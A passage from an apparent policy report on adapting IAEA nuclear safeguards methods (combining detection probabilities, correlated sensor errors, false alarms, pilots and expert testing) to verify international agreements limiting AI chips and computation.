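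| Quantity | Standard error if the analyst assumes independence | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two estimates | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Difference between them | 4.5% | 1.4% |

With a false alarm probability of 5%, the smallest amount of hidden work that the average can detect with 95% probability is 10.1% of the total, not the 7.4% it would be if the errors in the two estimates were independent. But the shared error cancels in the difference between the estimates, which makes the difference a more sensitive test for tampering with one of the sensors than it would be with independent errors. As with MUF and D, the analyst can use this extra sensitivity only after measuring how much error the two estimates share.

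#### Report the worst case over evasion routes

Baker and colleagues use a version of this rule. They treat the whole system's detection probability as roughly equal to the probability for the task at which inspectors are weakest.

They add that this approximation leaves out violations divided among several tasks. The probability of detecting these may be higher or lower, depending on how the results for the different tasks are correlated. As a precaution, inspectors can design each task to detect a smaller violation. Suppose an agreement aims to detect the undeclared use of 10,000 chips. If inspectors plan to detect 5,000 in known data centres and 5,000 in hidden ones, any split of 10,000 chips between the two will put at least 5,000 in one of them.

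#### Require two devices where nobody has measured performance

The IAEA grades seals and cameras in words and has a rule of dual cover. Both practices suit on-chip attestation and whistleblower programmes, for which the proposals give no measured detection probability. Assigning each a figure such as 0.9 would make the combined result look better founded than it is.

As with casks, the requirement should apply to each route separately. For undeclared work in a known data centre, attestation and a tap from another supplier would be two devices with different designs. But if inspectors judge both against records from the host, they also need evidence that the records are complete, such as a check on how much work the chips could have done.

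#### Include undeclared sites in the path analysis

Inspectors can't put taps or power sensors in a building they don't know about. There they would depend on tracking chips from the factory onward, on intelligence and on whistleblowers, and perhaps on chips designed to refuse unauthorised work. Counting six layers therefore overstates how well this route is covered.

Path analysis can also show where avoiding one measure increases exposure to another. In an example from Baker and colleagues, satellites might miss a data centre in an unusual location, but building it would involve specialised contractors, any of whom could report it. An analyst should estimate the chance of such a report for that path specifically, because a typical data centre has different builders.

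#### Decide in advance what an alarm means

More measures also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day, so even a false alarm probability of one in a million would produce a few false alarms a day on average. A violation, a software error or a random hardware fault could each cause a mismatch, and inspectors can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

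Inspectors could wait for two measures to raise an alarm before accusing anyone. If the measures are independent and each has a false alarm probability of 1%, the probability that both raise a false alarm is 0.01%. But if each detects a violation with probability 0.9, the probability that both detect it is 0.81, while the probability that at least one does is 0.99. Inspectors can keep most of the higher detection probability by treating a single alarm as a reason to investigate.

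Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence of responses, starting with a request for clarification. Inspectors could then examine the suspect site more closely, use more intrusive methods and, in an extreme case, demand that the state pause its data centres. Partial penalties could deter a state from accumulating many small, ambiguous violations.

### The case against borrowing, and the replies

Some critics doubt that the comparison with the IAEA is useful. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can check physical material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but that checking what an AI system can do requires comparable ability. In its view, an "IAEA for AI" that didn't solve this problem would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". *Position* (2026) makes the related point that the layers in a six-layer scheme for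 AI agreements mainly govern the infrastructure around a model's production, not the model itself.

These objections are strong against rules about a model's abilities or behaviour, but much weaker against a limit on how many chips a state owns, which inspectors could verify by checking declarations of ownership and searching for hidden data centres. The safeguards rules are therefore most useful for agreements that limit chips or computation. If an agreement also requires models to be safe, inspectors need reliable safety tests, which no method of combining detection probabilities can provide.

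#### Missing data

Nuclear plants have decades of repeated measurements, which analysts can use to estimate how large the errors are and how far they are shared across instruments. AI verification has no comparable record, so an analyst can reuse the formulas but not the error estimates that go into them.

Trials could supply some of those numbers, probably faster than in the nuclear field, because a laboratory can repeat a computation thousands of times without handling plutonium. The laboratory could run hidden computations on a cluster with both taps and power sensors, and count how often both miss the same computation.

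Such a trial measures the dependence directly, but only for the kinds of hidden work the laboratory tried. A state would choose its method of evasion deliberately, and might use one the laboratory did not try.

#### Changing software

An IAEA seal can stay in use for years without a design change, but an AI company can change its software at any time, so test results may not apply to the next version. If a laboratory needs 299 successful tests to show that a miss probability is below 1%, it may have to repeat all of them after an important update.

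Engineers can limit this problem by keeping the parts that collect evidence simple. Cankaya's taps have fixed functions and run no software that anyone can reprogram. Only the computers that examine the evidence change, and updating them can help inspectors because better software can find violations in old records. The laboratory would still have to retest those computers, but not the taps.

#### One flaw in every chip

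A flaw in a chip's design affects every chip of that model, and manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

This is a good reason not to rely on attestation alone, and it supports the requirement for two different devices. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring hardware outside the chips in as little as several months. A flaw could still affect every copy of that hardware, but engineers could replace it without replacing the AI chips. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept the added equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors,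 and ideally less than 1%.

#### No lasting trace

Computation leaves no material to measure again, so a violation that every device misses may be impossible to find later. Fingerprints partly solve this problem. If a tap has recorded the fingerprint of some traffic, an inspector can ask the host for the matching data at any later time, and the host fails the check if it can't produce it.

This works only while the host has to keep the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that storing it for perhaps a few days could protect personal and secret information, whereas Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to return to old records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a model processes adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost is not the obstacle. Negotiators would have to decide how much confidentiality to give up to give inspectors more time to find a violation.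 Inspectors would have no fingerprints from a hidden data centre.

#### Pilots and joint tests

Early pilots have tested single components. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined used security features in AI chips to run confidential safety tests. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments on proving that a computer's memory holds nothing undeclared. Cankaya has reproduced a small language model's output exactly on different hardware, which matters because inspectors who re-run declared work need to know whether a mismatch has an innocent cause.

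Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilots, then having leading experts try to defeat the system, and only then manufacturing it at scale. Harack and colleagues point out that crucial parts of nuclear arms control agreements also needed repeated revision before they worked.

A pilot with willing companies can show how often devices break down or raise false alarms, and whether these problems tend to hit several devices at once. It can't show how the devices perform against a government that is trying to hide something. The expert attacks have to test that, and they have to target the whole system, because separate teams attacking the taps and the sensors won't learn whether a single method defeats both.
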